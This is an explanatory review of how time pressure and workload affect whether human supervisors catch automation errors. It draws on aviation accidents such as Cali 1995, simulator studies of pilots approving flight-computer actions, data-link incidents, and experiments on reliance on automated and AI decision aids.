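# Time Pressure, Workload and Whether Human Supervisors Catch Machine Errors

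## What supervisors are asked to catch, and why they miss it

Many automated systems have a human supervisor, someone who has to notice when the machine gets something wrong and stop it. Pilots supervise autopilots and flight computers, plant operators supervise control systems, and office staff increasingly supervise AI systems that draft decisions for their approval. Researchers have spent decades studying when supervisors miss errors. The key measure is the detection rate, the share of machine errors that the supervisor notices in time to act. Too little time or too much other work may lower it.

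### The accident near Cali

Both were present on the evening of 20 December 1995, when American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, flew into a mountain while descending to Cali, Colombia. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's Aeronautica Civil, ruled out the weather and any fault in the aircraft, and attributed the accident to what the crew did in the last few minutes.

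The flight was running about two hours late. The pilots expected to land on runway 01 and had already loaded that approach into the flight management computer, which stores a route and steers the aircraft along it. At 21:36:31 the controller offered a straight-in approach to runway 19 instead. They discussed it for four seconds and accepted. The first officer remarked, "We'll have to scramble to get down." They had to find the chart for the new approach, read it, enter the approach in the computer, compare the entries with the chart, recalculate speeds and altitudes, descend faster than planned, watch the course and keep talking to the controller.

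The chart marked Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway, with the letter R, and one of the pilots typed R. In the computer's database, R referred to Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá about 132 miles to the east-northeast, and Rozo came up only if the pilot typed its full name. The computer listed twelve beacons under R, nearest first, with Romeo at the top, and the pilot selected Romeo. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line ran off the edge of the map towards the east-northeast, then became solid once they pressed the button to execute the change. American's rules required pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's agreement before pressing that button, but the pilots on this flight did neither.

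The aircraft turned left, roughly at a right angle to its proper course, and flew east for about a minute while descending. At 21:38:49 the first officer asked where they were. The crew turned back to the right, towards the runway, but by then there was high ground in between. The ground proximity alarm sounded at 21:41:15, and the cockpit recording ended thirteen seconds later, less than five minutes after the controller's offer.

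### Supervisory control and the steps of catching an error

Engineers call the arrangement in that cockpit supervisory control, in which the person gives the machine its goals and the machine does the direct controlling. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written for the US Air Force, adopts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five human roles. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, teaches it (by typing in a route, for example), monitors what it does, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. Errors can enter at any of these stages. The error at Cali was a wrong entry made at the teaching stage. People generally find a wrong entry easier to detect than a wrong plan, but this one still got past the pilots' monitoring.

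To catch an error, a supervisor has to notice that something is off, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it while there is still time. The Cali crew noticed that something was off, but they didn't understand what it was. When the first officer asked where they were heading, the captain answered that he didn't know. Both pilots kept looking for a beacon called Tulua, which they had already passed. Their decision to turn towards the runway would have been reasonable from the position they thought they were in.

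Supervisors can miss an error even in the last step, when they respond to an alarm. When the alarm sounded, the pilots applied full power within about two seconds and pulled the nose up, but neither retracted the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had raised earlier to descend faster. Aeronautica Civil cites an initial study which found that retracting them one second into the manoeuvre would have put the aircraft about 150 feet above the point of impact, perhaps high enough to clear the trees on the ridge.

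In an April 1994 accident at Nagoya, Japan, the crew got stuck at the second step. According to Olson, the copilot of an Airbus A300 had accidentally engaged a mode in which the autopilot tries to climb away from the runway, while both pilots were trying to land. They could feel that they were fighting something but never worked out what it was, so they didn't disengage the autopilot, the one action that would have ended the struggle, and 264 people died. The crew's response would still count as a success in a study that measured only whether supervisors notice a fault.

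Designers can place the supervisor in this sequence in two basic ways. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the supervisor explicitly approves. Under management by exception, it acts on its own unless the supervisor overrides it. Consent guarantees a moment when the supervisor could check the machine's plan, but it doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will check. The Boeing's computer would not fly a changed route until a pilot pressed the execute button, so the turn towards Bogotá had a pilot's consent, even though the evidence against it was drawn on the map.

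### Bias, complacency, and a check that nobody had time for

Writers often use two terms for this kind of failure, automation bias and complacency, as if they were interchangeable. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which the supervisor fails to act on a problem because the machine gave no prompt, and commission errors, in which the supervisor acts on a wrong output despite available evidence that contradicts it. Some writers use these two terms more loosely. Olson, for example, counts any failure to intervene as an omission and any wrong control action as a commission, and in that sense automation has made commissions in the cockpit rarer and omissions more common. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant.

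That last definition requires anyone who calls a supervisor complacent to say how much checking would have been right. People who use the word after an accident tend to skip this step. Some evidence from Cali supports the charge. The captain had flown there thirteen times without incident, and Aeronautica Civil thought that repetition could have dulled his vigilance, and that the first officer, who had never been there, relied on the captain's experience. Pilots had also learned in training that the flight computer either works or fails outright, so when it was plainly working, they had no reason to suspect the route. Trouble with the computer looked like a typing mistake that they could fix by typing more.

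But the investigators also described the crew as saturated with tasks, and they blamed the unverified entry mainly on the pilots' hurry. A supervisor who skips a check for lack of time isn't necessarily complacent. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a reminder to be vigilant doesn't help someone who has six other things to do in the next minute. We can't tell from the voice recording which explanation is right. The crew were at least partly responsible for the hurry, because they could have declined the runway or broken off the approach later. The only sign that either pilot thought about the time is the captain asking whether they had time to pull out the chart.

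### Two routes to noticing

Supervisors notice errors in two ways. They can check a particular indication against what they know it should show, or a signal can alert them, such as a flashing light, a change of colour or a voice calling "terrain".

According to the research Olson reviews, pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely given up the general sweep of the instruments. Instead, they look at specific indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This saves effort and works for errors that show up where the pilot is looking, but it works badly when the machine does something extra. On some flight computers, for example, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions the crew had entered for the descent. Pilots often miss the deletion because they don't expect it and so don't look for it.

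Something similar happened at Cali before the runway changed. When the captain entered a direct course to the Cali beacon, the computer removed every point in between from the display, including Tulua. Neither pilot seems to have realised this until they had passed Tulua, and by then little on the display showed that it was behind them. Boeing had already developed a software change that kept such points on the screen, but this aircraft didn't have it.

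An expectation can also contain the same error as the entry it is supposed to test. The pilots believed that R meant Rozo, so if one of them had rechecked what he had typed, he would have seen the R he expected. They could have found the mistake only by comparing the entry with something independent of that belief, such as the coordinates or the direction of the line on the map.

The second route doesn't require the supervisor to suspect anything, but it does require a salient signal, one that draws attention without being looked for. Many displays contain the necessary information but don't make it salient. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error missed it because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. At Cali the wrong turn triggered no alarm, and the first salient signal was the ground proximity warning,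 which detected the mountain rather than the turn.

### What time pressure does to judgement

Time pressure and workload usually occur together, as they did that evening, and an accident report can't separate their effects. Time pressure exists when the time available for a decision is short compared with the time a proper check needs. Workload is the total demand of all the supervisor's concurrent tasks. Someone whose only job is to accept or reject a single proposed drug dose within five seconds is under severe time pressure but has almost no workload. A control-room operator who looks after four processes and a telephone, and who may leave any proposal pending until the end of the shift, has a heavy workload but no time pressure on any one check. When a deadline is fixed, though, workload creates time pressure, because every other task takes time away from the check.

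The general effects of deadlines on judgement are fairly well established. According to Olson's summary of a review by the psychologists Edland and Svenson, people who are short of time use less information or use it less deeply, give more weight to the sources they consider important, and tend to stick to one strategy. Their performance falls as a result. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, describe the adaptations behind these changes. People can think faster, or they can filter, attending to what seems important and dropping the rest. Those who do more of one tend to do less of the other. Some fall back on habit, and a few carry on as if there were no deadline.

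More recent laboratory work puts numbers on the filtering. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, tracked the eyes of 26 students who chose between a sure sum and a gamble, sometimes at leisure and sometimes within one second. At leisure their eyes came to rest on the options about ten times per choice, and under the limit about five times. The limit also moved their attention from the gamble to the sure option, which is the easier of the two to take in. (The students also heard different instructions in the two conditions, to consider carefully in one and to be quick in the other, so not all of the difference need come from the clock.)

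People short of time dropped the least informative features first in *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The study modelled the choices of people who had learned over 240 trials to pick out a "treasure" by its colour, shape, contour and line orientation. The model that best matched their behaviour used all four features when they had two seconds per choice, three when they had three quarters of a second, and two when they had half a second.

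Simplifying under time pressure is reasonable for many decisions. Maule and Summers point out that a simple rule can beat a thorough one under a deadline, because knowing a little about several good options is more useful than knowing everything about one or two. They also cite an experiment in which time pressure made people less susceptible to the wording of a choice. Gong and colleagues found the opposite, using gambles with equivalent sums throughout. Without a time limit, their students took the gamble in 36 per cent of cases when the sure option was worded as a gain and 49 per cent when it was worded as a loss. With one second to choose, the figures were 11 and 85 per cent. The direction of such effects evidently depends on the task, so the percentages from these gambles can't be assumed to apply in cockpits.

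Filtering is more dangerous in supervision than these experiments suggest. If a machine is right nearly every time, a check that would expose an error, such as comparing coordinates before pressing execute, finds nothing wrong nearly every time. Experience therefore makes the check look like the least informative part of the supervisor's job, and a sensible person in a hurry drops it first.

Time pressure more regularly lowers accuracy when the task is to find something. Across studies of visual search, including X-ray screening, people under time pressure trade accuracy for speed, according to *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, an eye-tracking study from 2026. In *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches*, Cambronero-Delgadillo, Körner and colleagues (2025) had people look for a T among Ls in two successive displays. As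 time pressure rose, accuracy stayed high on the first display but dropped on the second. If supervisors behave likewise, a test that covers only the first item in a queue will overestimate their accuracy. Olson and Sarter used airline pilots in a simulator to study a separate question, whether time pressure lowers detection among professionals checking a machine in their own trade.

The tendency to keep one strategy is clearest at Cali. Aeronautica Civil found no sign that either pilot reconsidered runway 19 after those first four seconds, even though the pilots couldn't brief the approach properly, couldn't find two of the points it depended on, and had flown in the wrong direction for a minute.

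### Narrowed attention and the inverted U

Heavy workload also makes people fix on a few prominent cues and stop taking in the others, an effect psychologists call attentional narrowing or cognitive tunnelling. Olson's example is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in the Florida Everglades. The crew were so preoccupied with a burned-out indicator light for the landing gear that they didn't notice the aircraft slowly descending. The captain at Cali likewise fixed on repeatedly trying to find Tulua through the computer, while neither pilot used the charts or commented on the descent. Automation can make this worse because it tends to reduce work during the cruise, when pilots have little to do, and add work on departure and arrival, when route changes come quickly and pilots have to type each one in.

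Too little work can also cause trouble, since bored people monitor poorly. Olson combines the two extremes into an inverted U, with the best performance at moderate workload, and calls it the Yerkes–Dodson law. "Law" is too strong a word, because Yerkes and Dodson's 1908 study was of mice learning to avoid electric shocks, and the curve now named after them has no unit of workload and no way to predict where the peak lies for a given job. Almost any result can be made to fit, because a drop in performance can always be attributed to either too much work or too little. The curve is a fair, rough warning against both extremes, but a designer can't use it to determine whether a particular supervisor has too much or too little to do. That requires measuring error detection in the job itself.

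## Listing the errors to be caught: the airline pilot study

Designers of supervision first have to decide which machine errors the supervisor must catch, and learn which of those people tend to miss. At Cali, comparing the entry with its coordinates would have exposed the wrong beacon, but not the removal of Tulua from the map. Designers therefore need to list errors by kind, and an experiment with airline pilots in the late 1990s offers a way to do this.

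### Thirty pilots, eight descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in a simulator. During the descents, the pilots received a series of clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions on where to fly, how high and how fast. The clearances came by data link, as written messages instead of radio calls. The cockpit computers worked under management by consent.

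Each descent contained a different automation-induced conflict, a mismatch between what the machine proposes or does and what the supervisor intends or the situation requires. A pilot who caught the conflict could reject the machine's proposal or correct its actions. The researchers examined this performance and verbal protocols, which are records of what people say about their thinking. These records help distinguish a pilot who never noticed a problem from one who noticed it and let it pass.

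Olson and Sarter (1999) varied four factors in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*: the kind of automation-induced conflict, time pressure, whether the data link display was text or graphic, and "gating". Gating is whether the data link can send a clearance directly to the cockpit computers so that the pilot doesn't have to type it in.

The pilots often failed to detect the problem and let the machine go ahead, and time pressure made this worse. They did particularly badly when the clearance was sound but the computers carried it out inappropriately. Of these errors, they were most likely to miss those where the computers did more than the pilots expected. So time pressure lowers detection among professionals checking a machine in their own trade, at least in this simulator.

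The size of the differences is harder to judge, because the abstracts of the article and of the dissertation behind it, Olson (1999), *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, rank the conditions without giving a detection rate for any of them. It's also unclear from either abstract whether the graphic display helped. A designer can use the ranking to decide what to test first, but not to predict how many errors a supervisor will miss.

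### Goal conflicts and implementation conflicts

Olson and Sarter described five kinds of conflict, divided into two groups by a distinction from a survey of pilots they had published the year before. In a goal conflict, the instruction given to the machine is either inappropriate or impossible. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound, but the machine does less than the supervisor expects, more than expected, or something else.

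| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The instruction breaks a rule or some other constraint on the flight | A clearance to fly faster than the rules allow at that height |
| Impossible goal | The instruction doesn't fit the aircraft's current state | A clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Less than expected | The machine carries out only part of what the supervisor expects | A new route loads without its departure procedure |
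| Other than expected | The machine does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way | The autopilot reads a descent angle as a rate of descent |
| More than expected | The machine does what the supervisor asked and something else too | A change of runway also deletes altitude limits |

The autopilot example comes from a fatal mistake in January 1992, when the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, so the entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway, as Olson recounts in the Air Force review.

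A pilot can find a goal conflict before the machine does anything, by comparing the instruction with the rules, the flight plan or the altimeter. An implementation conflict isn't visible in the instruction, so the pilot can catch it at this stage only by predicting how the computers will carry the instruction out. Otherwise the pilot approves a clearance that seems sensible, and that approval covers whatever the computers do next. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' actions and comments that the pilots had trouble making these predictions, and that the machine's feedback was too poor to make up for it.

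This weakens the case for consent as a safeguard. A request for approval comes at a good time to catch a bad instruction, but evidence of bad execution may not exist yet.

### The runway change that deletes altitude limits

The runway change in the table involves no malfunction. One crew described it in NASA ASRS's *FMC* (2003), a bulletin of reports that pilots had sent to the US space agency's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They were descending towards runway 25L with the arrival procedure's altitude limits in the flight computer, including a requirement to cross one point at or above 14,000 feet. When they had to change to runway 24R, they selected the new runway and the computer dropped the limits. Neither pilot caught it. They were about two miles short of the point, and already down to 12,700 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude.

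According to Olson, the designers made the computer discard the old descent profile because a change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new profile. The computer can't determine whether a particular change reverses the landing direction, and unlike a human colleague, it can't ask. Runways are numbered by compass heading in tens of degrees, so 25L and 24R point in almost the same direction, and the original limits still applied for this crew.

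The change looks successful to the pilot, who asked for runway 24R and finds it when checking. If the computer had done less than expected, the old runway would still be there and the pilot would notice. But because the computer did more than expected, the pilot sees the requested runway, which seems to confirm that all is well. The extra action was a deletion somewhere else, so the only sign of it is a gap.

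A pilot could guard against this by knowing in advance everything that a runway change affects. That is a lot to know, because functions in a flight computer are coupled, meaning that an entry in one can alter several others. The computer also holds far more data than its small screen can show at once, so the pilot has to suspect a problem, remember which page would reveal it, and open that page.

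Pilots may miss an error even after opening the page. In Olson's dissertation research, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a cluttered page missed an error on it. Pilots who didn't open the page lacked information they needed to detect the error, so the share of all pilots who missed it was presumably higher.

Sometimes the extra change is visible but tiny. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a simulated Boeing 747-400 flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles that included a change of departure runway. Changing the runway deleted the takeoff speeds and turned one altitude limit from 9000 into 9000A, which means "at or above 9,000 feet" and so no longer stops the aircraft from climbing higher. A pilot who checked only that the number was still there would have missed the added letter.

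Runway changes also tend to come when a crew is busy. Another crew in the NASA bulletin received a new runway and a new radio frequency together, found that the computer had dropped the points on their arrival route, and missed a 16,000-foot limit while dealing with these changes. In a third case, the captain was off the air traffic frequency collecting airport information when the first officer entered the new runway. The captain returned with a fresh view of the altitude, saw that they were too high and told the first officer to descend quickly, but it was too late to meet the limit, and they crossed the point about 600 feet above it.

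### Loading clearances automatically

Letting the data link fill in the computer could prevent pilots' typing mistakes, but Olson's dissertation research found that pilots whose clearances loaded automatically were less likely to notice the error in an instruction to descend to an altitude above their current one. In the Air Force review, Olson attributes this to their poorer knowledge of the aircraft's current state. When the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, some of them intervened late or in the wrong way, for example by troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

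Typing probably served as an unplanned check, because a pilot who enters an altitude by hand has to read it and may then compare it with the altimeter. Automatic loading saves the typing but also removes the need to read the altitude. An impossible goal ought to be among the easier errors to catch, since the evidence against it is on the main instruments, but the pilot must read the instruction closely enough to make the comparison.

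Manual entry can also lead to errors. In one incident in NASA ASRS's *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), the captain of a Boeing 737-800 received a new route by data link, took it for permission to fly direct to a single point, and had the first officer program that by hand. Both pilots overlooked an earlier point in the message, and a controller noticed the aircraft turning the wrong way. The captain blamed "expectation bias" and resolved to read the whole message, use the load function, and compare the loaded route with the clearance before executing it. Automatic loading would probably have prevented this error, because the computer would have loaded the part of the message that the pilots missed.

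Loading has since become normal practice in the United States. L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) tells crews to use the load prompt whenever it is available. But a loading function can do more than the crew expects, as pilots leaving Teterboro, a business airport in New Jersey, found in 2022.

Before departure, these crews had entered a runway and a departure procedure, the published path that an aircraft follows after takeoff. Some then received a changed route by data link and loaded it. According to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2022), the new route didn't contain the departure procedure, and loading it erased the one already in the computer, along with its altitude limits. The runway could stay in the computer, so part of what the crew had entered still looked intact.

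Twenty aircraft deviated from their paths that year at Teterboro, which lies in some of the busiest airspace in the country. According to *Recommended Procedures for Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, an August 2023 safety alert from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, they flew straight into the corridor for aircraft arriving at Newark, and controllers had to turn them away from traffic. The FAA said the probable cause was the crews' failure to re-enter the departure procedure by hand. An earlier FAA notice, *Teterboro,NJ (TEB) RUUDY SID deviations* (2022), had warned that Newark arrivals passed only 1,000 feet above aircraft on this departure.

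Expertise didn't reliably protect people from this mistake. Rich Boll, who chaired an NBAA working group on air traffic and flight technology, had once lost a departure procedure in the same way. He said, "I should have known better, yet I still made the mistake."

The Teterboro case also shows a weakness in the classification. The same machine action can belong in two categories, because the categories depend on what the supervisor expects. The machine did less than expected for crews who thought the new route would include the departure procedure, but more than expected for crews who thought their earlier entry would survive. Both groups needed to check the departure procedure again after loading the route, and in practice that remedy matters more than the label.

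### Trust and experience

Olson's dissertation links poor detection with high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automated systems. A pilot who assumes that controllers don't make mistakes has little reason to question a clearance. The link with low trust in automation is more surprising, because the usual worry about complacency is that people trust machines too much. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation used it less and so understood it less, or perhaps a poor understanding of it produced both the distrust and the misses. The experimenters didn't set out to vary trust, so these results are probably correlations, and they give no grounds for trying to make supervisors more trusting. They do suggest that telling supervisors to be suspicious of the machine won't be enough if they don't know what to look for.

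The effect of experience was also uneven. Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automated data link. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and hadn't yet gained enough experience to replace it. That is plausible, but dividing 30 pilots by flying hours leaves small groups, so the pattern could be due to chance. It's still a good reason to test supervisors with intermediate experience, not only beginners and experts.

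### How far the results carry beyond the simulator

Thirty pilots is a respectable number for a study that needs trained professionals and a simulator, but they all flew one type of aircraft. The bigger limitation is that the eight descents had only one automation-induced conflict each, spread over five kinds, so there were fewer than two examples of each kind on average. If pilots often missed an example in which the computers did more than expected, something specific to that example, such as an unusually cluttered page, could be partly responsible. The argument about expectations makes the general result believable, and the runway and Teterboro incidents fit it, but a firmer ranking would need several different errors of each kind.

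Errors were also unrealistically frequent. Something went wrong in every descent, and by the third or fourth a pilot might well have started looking for it. Real supervisors can go for weeks without meeting a serious error, which suggests that they would catch a smaller share. But a pilot in a simulator also knows that nobody can die, and might take less care. The first effect seems likely to be larger, but we can't tell from this experiment.

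The displays in the study dated from the 1990s. Data link has since come into everyday use, and crews still misread or miss its messages. One crew descending towards Chicago's Midway airport received three in less than two minutes, according to a report in the 2023 NASA ASRS bulletin. They set the altitude limit given in one message but did not acknowledge the message properly. They overlooked another, which cleared them direct to a point on their route, until a controller asked about it. Landing data also arrived during this time, with a chime that sounded like the one for air traffic messages. An earlier simulation study, *Re-examination of Mixed media Communication*, found that when messages came close together, pilots took longer to respond and went back more often to the menu of earlier data link messages.

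Some crews over the North Atlantic have misunderstood what their aircraft's system sends on their behalf. Shieff (2026), in *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks*, explains that controllers send a new route by data link, the crew replies that they will comply, and about five minutes later the controllers ask them to confirm their assigned route. The system transmits whichever route is active, so if the crew answers before loading the new route, it sends the old one, which they don't expect. It is the controllers' computer that detects the mismatch. The agency that monitors the region counted 475 lateral errors in 2025, 71 per cent more than the year before. That total isn't limited to data link mistakes, and controllers went back to voice for some of these route changes in May 2025, so the rise can't be used to measure this one misunderstanding.

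These incident reports show that the kinds of error in the experiment also occur in service, on newer equipment, with working crews. They don't give a detection rate. Crews who caught the error in time had less to report, and NASA doesn't verify the accounts it receives.

*Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) describes a later experiment that extends the study to what pilots do after they notice a problem. Twelve airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulator flight with a second pilot who was working with the researchers. The flight included three tasks and events likely to lead pilots into errors or mistaken assessments. The researchers compared the pilots' actions with an ideal sequence for managing each problem, which the pilots seldom followed. They often detected the problem late and rarely tried to diagnose it, both because they lacked the necessary knowledge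 and because time was short. Many instead used inefficient, generic recoveries and relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences.

Skipping the diagnosis can be sensible when time is short. A pilot who breaks off an approach doesn't need to know which entry was wrong. But a generic response works only if it is safe for every error that could cause the same symptoms. Using more automation, for example, may not be safe if the automation is still using the faulty entry. A list of errors should therefore include the response to each one and identify any response that is safe for several.

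### Making such a list in another field

The same approach works wherever a person approves what a machine will do, such as in a hospital prescribing system where a doctor approves each change to a patient's drugs.

1. Write down every instruction that the doctor can give or approve, and where it comes from. People check instructions from a trusted source less closely, as the pilots seem to have done with air traffic control.

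2. For each instruction, look for errors of all five kinds. A dose of a drug to which the patient is allergic is an inappropriate goal, and an order to stop a drug that the patient isn't taking is an impossible one. The system might change tomorrow's dose and leave today's as it was (less than expected), record a weekly dose as a daily one (other than expected), or cancel the blood tests attached to the old drug (more than expected).

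3. Find the extra actions by examining the machine, since its users may not know about them. Run each instruction on a test copy of the system and compare all the stored data before and after. Try instructions in sequence too. At Teterboro the problem appeared only when a crew loaded a new route after entering a departure procedure.

4. Ask several doctors, with different amounts of experience on the system, to predict what each instruction will change. Mark every change that they fail to predict. If the pilot study is a guide, these are the errors that they are least likely to see.

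5. Search incident reports for errors that nobody thought of. Use them to add entries to the list, but not to estimate how often doctors miss each error.

6. Beside each entry, note where the evidence appears, whether the doctor would normally look there, and what the doctor should do about it. Note also how long the doctor has before the error does harm.

Engineers who need a more formal procedure can start with *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), which adapts an established method of hazard analysis to systems that people and automated controllers run together. It focuses on cases in which a person misunderstands what the machine is doing and so gives it an inappropriate command.

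## Working out whether there is time to check

Once designers know how long the supervisor has before each error does harm, they can compare that with how long a person needs to catch it. If catching the error takes longer, even the most careful supervisor will not catch it in time.

### The time budget

In a timed veto, a machine announces what it is about to do, waits a set time for an objection and then acts. Suppose the wait is 30 seconds, and the supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice a new proposal, 20 to check it and 5 to stop it. The total is 35 seconds, so the objection comes five seconds too late.

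The 30-second window starts when the proposal appears, whether or not anyone is looking, and the objection has to take effect before the window closes. The 20-second check may therefore take too long, even though it seems to leave time to spare. Physical machines can also be slow to respond. At Cali the pilots reacted to the alarm almost at once, but the aircraft still needed time to climb.

The designer can lengthen the window or shorten any of the steps. A sound that cuts the time to notice from 10 seconds to 3 brings the total down to 28 seconds, which fits the window on average. But if the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, about a third of attempts will run over, and the designer would need a window of about 36 seconds to cover 95% of attempts. Real response times usually include more very slow cases than a bell curve does, so it's better to time actual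 checks and plan for the slow ones.

The designer should time checks of both correct and incorrect proposals, because either can take longer. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had volunteers look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Correct answers took 2.8 seconds on average when there was a weapon and 5.3 seconds when there wasn't. People can stop searching once they find a weapon, but they have to look through the whole bag to clear it. With machine advice, wrong proposals can take longer to check. Strickland and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that people who correctly rejected wrong advice answered more slowly than on matched cases without advice.

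People may also hurry more than a time limit requires. In Haduong and Smith's *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), 302 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Without a time limit, they spent about 30 seconds on each review. When a timer gave them 30 seconds to earn a bonus, they spent about 20. They had some reason to hurry, since some reviews had taken more than 30 seconds without the timer, but they still left a third of the time unused. So a visible countdown can lead supervisors to spend less time checking than the designer allowed.

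A quota can create time pressure even if no single proposal has a deadline. A reviewer who receives 200 proposals an hour has 18 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the reviewer can complete only 180 an hour. The other 20 must wait or go through unchecked, unless the reviewer checks all 200 a little less thoroughly, which is harder for a manager to spot.

### Evidence that hurry can help

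In some experiments, supervisors made fewer mistakes when they were short of time, because they stopped second-guessing a machine that was usually right.

Rice and colleagues presented the idea at a human factors conference in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which people looked for targets in a simulation of an uncrewed aircraft, with the help of an automated aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time people had to evaluate its recommendations. People depended on the aid more when they were hurried, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

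Another experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) suggests where the gain came from. According to the summary in Tunstall and Rice's *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with enough time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

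The people who weren't hurried evidently used some of their extra time to overrule correct advice. A supervisor who refuses or changes a correct proposal makes a false rejection. If an aid is right 95 times in 100, overruling it does more harm than good unless the person is good at spotting its errors.

Complying with an aid under time pressure can become a habit that continues when there is more time. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, gave 72 students an aid that was 95 per cent reliable. Students who worked under time pressure in the first session kept following the aid in the second, even if they had more time to overrule it, and they performed just as well as before. This habit works well while the aid stays reliable, but if a software update makes the aid worse, supervisors who learned the job in a hurry may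 keep accepting its proposals even when they have plenty of time to check them.

The size of the gain depends on the task. Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, probably because someone who can see the target without help gains little from following the aid.

### Experiments in which hurry did not help

In Rieger and colleagues' luggage experiment, following the aid more often would have been a mistake. The 45 volunteers, all novices, uncovered each X-ray image bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it each person looked at. Some volunteers had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. For half of the bags, they first saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time.

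Volunteers given 10 seconds got 90.4 per cent of the bags right, and those given 5 seconds got 83.7 per cent. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. The hurried volunteers relied on the aid no more than the others did. Having the aid made people slightly less accurate overall (86.3 per cent, against 88.3 per cent without it), which isn't surprising, since they were better at the task than the aid was. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people with little choice but to follow the machine.

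The time limit also affected where people missed weapons. In each half of the experiment, 70 per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Volunteers with 10 seconds did equally well wherever the weapon was, but those with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when it was in another quarter. If this carries over to supervision, time pressure will most reduce supervisors' chances of catching errors in unexpected places, such as altitude limits disappearing when a pilot changes the runway.

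Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, later tested a highly reliable aid. Their participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image. Without the aid, time pressure made people worse at telling images that contained a target from images that didn't. With it, time pressure did no harm. People searched less when they were hurried and also when they had the aid, so they were probably following its recommendations without checking them thoroughly. But they always did worse than the aid would have done alone, and even the hurried ones didn't match it as Rice and Keller's participants had. (It may also matter whether people see the advice before or after they have inspected the image themselves, according to Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020).)

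Time pressure also affects whether people ask a machine for a proposal, which is a separate decision from whether to accept one. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions. They could do it by hand or ask the computer for a plan, which would obey the rules but usually wouldn't be the best. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

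The hurried version doubled the odds of using the computer's planner, though with so few participants the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4. The time pressure did not measurably change the quality of the plans. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The best result under time pressure came from someone who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then reassigned two missiles.

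### Pathologists with ten seconds

Experts doing a familiar task also rely on advice more when time is short. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false result if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing.

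Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone followed wrong advice to a wrong answer. This happened 19 times in 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. In another 29 cases, good advice led an expert to correct a wrong judgement. The AI also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

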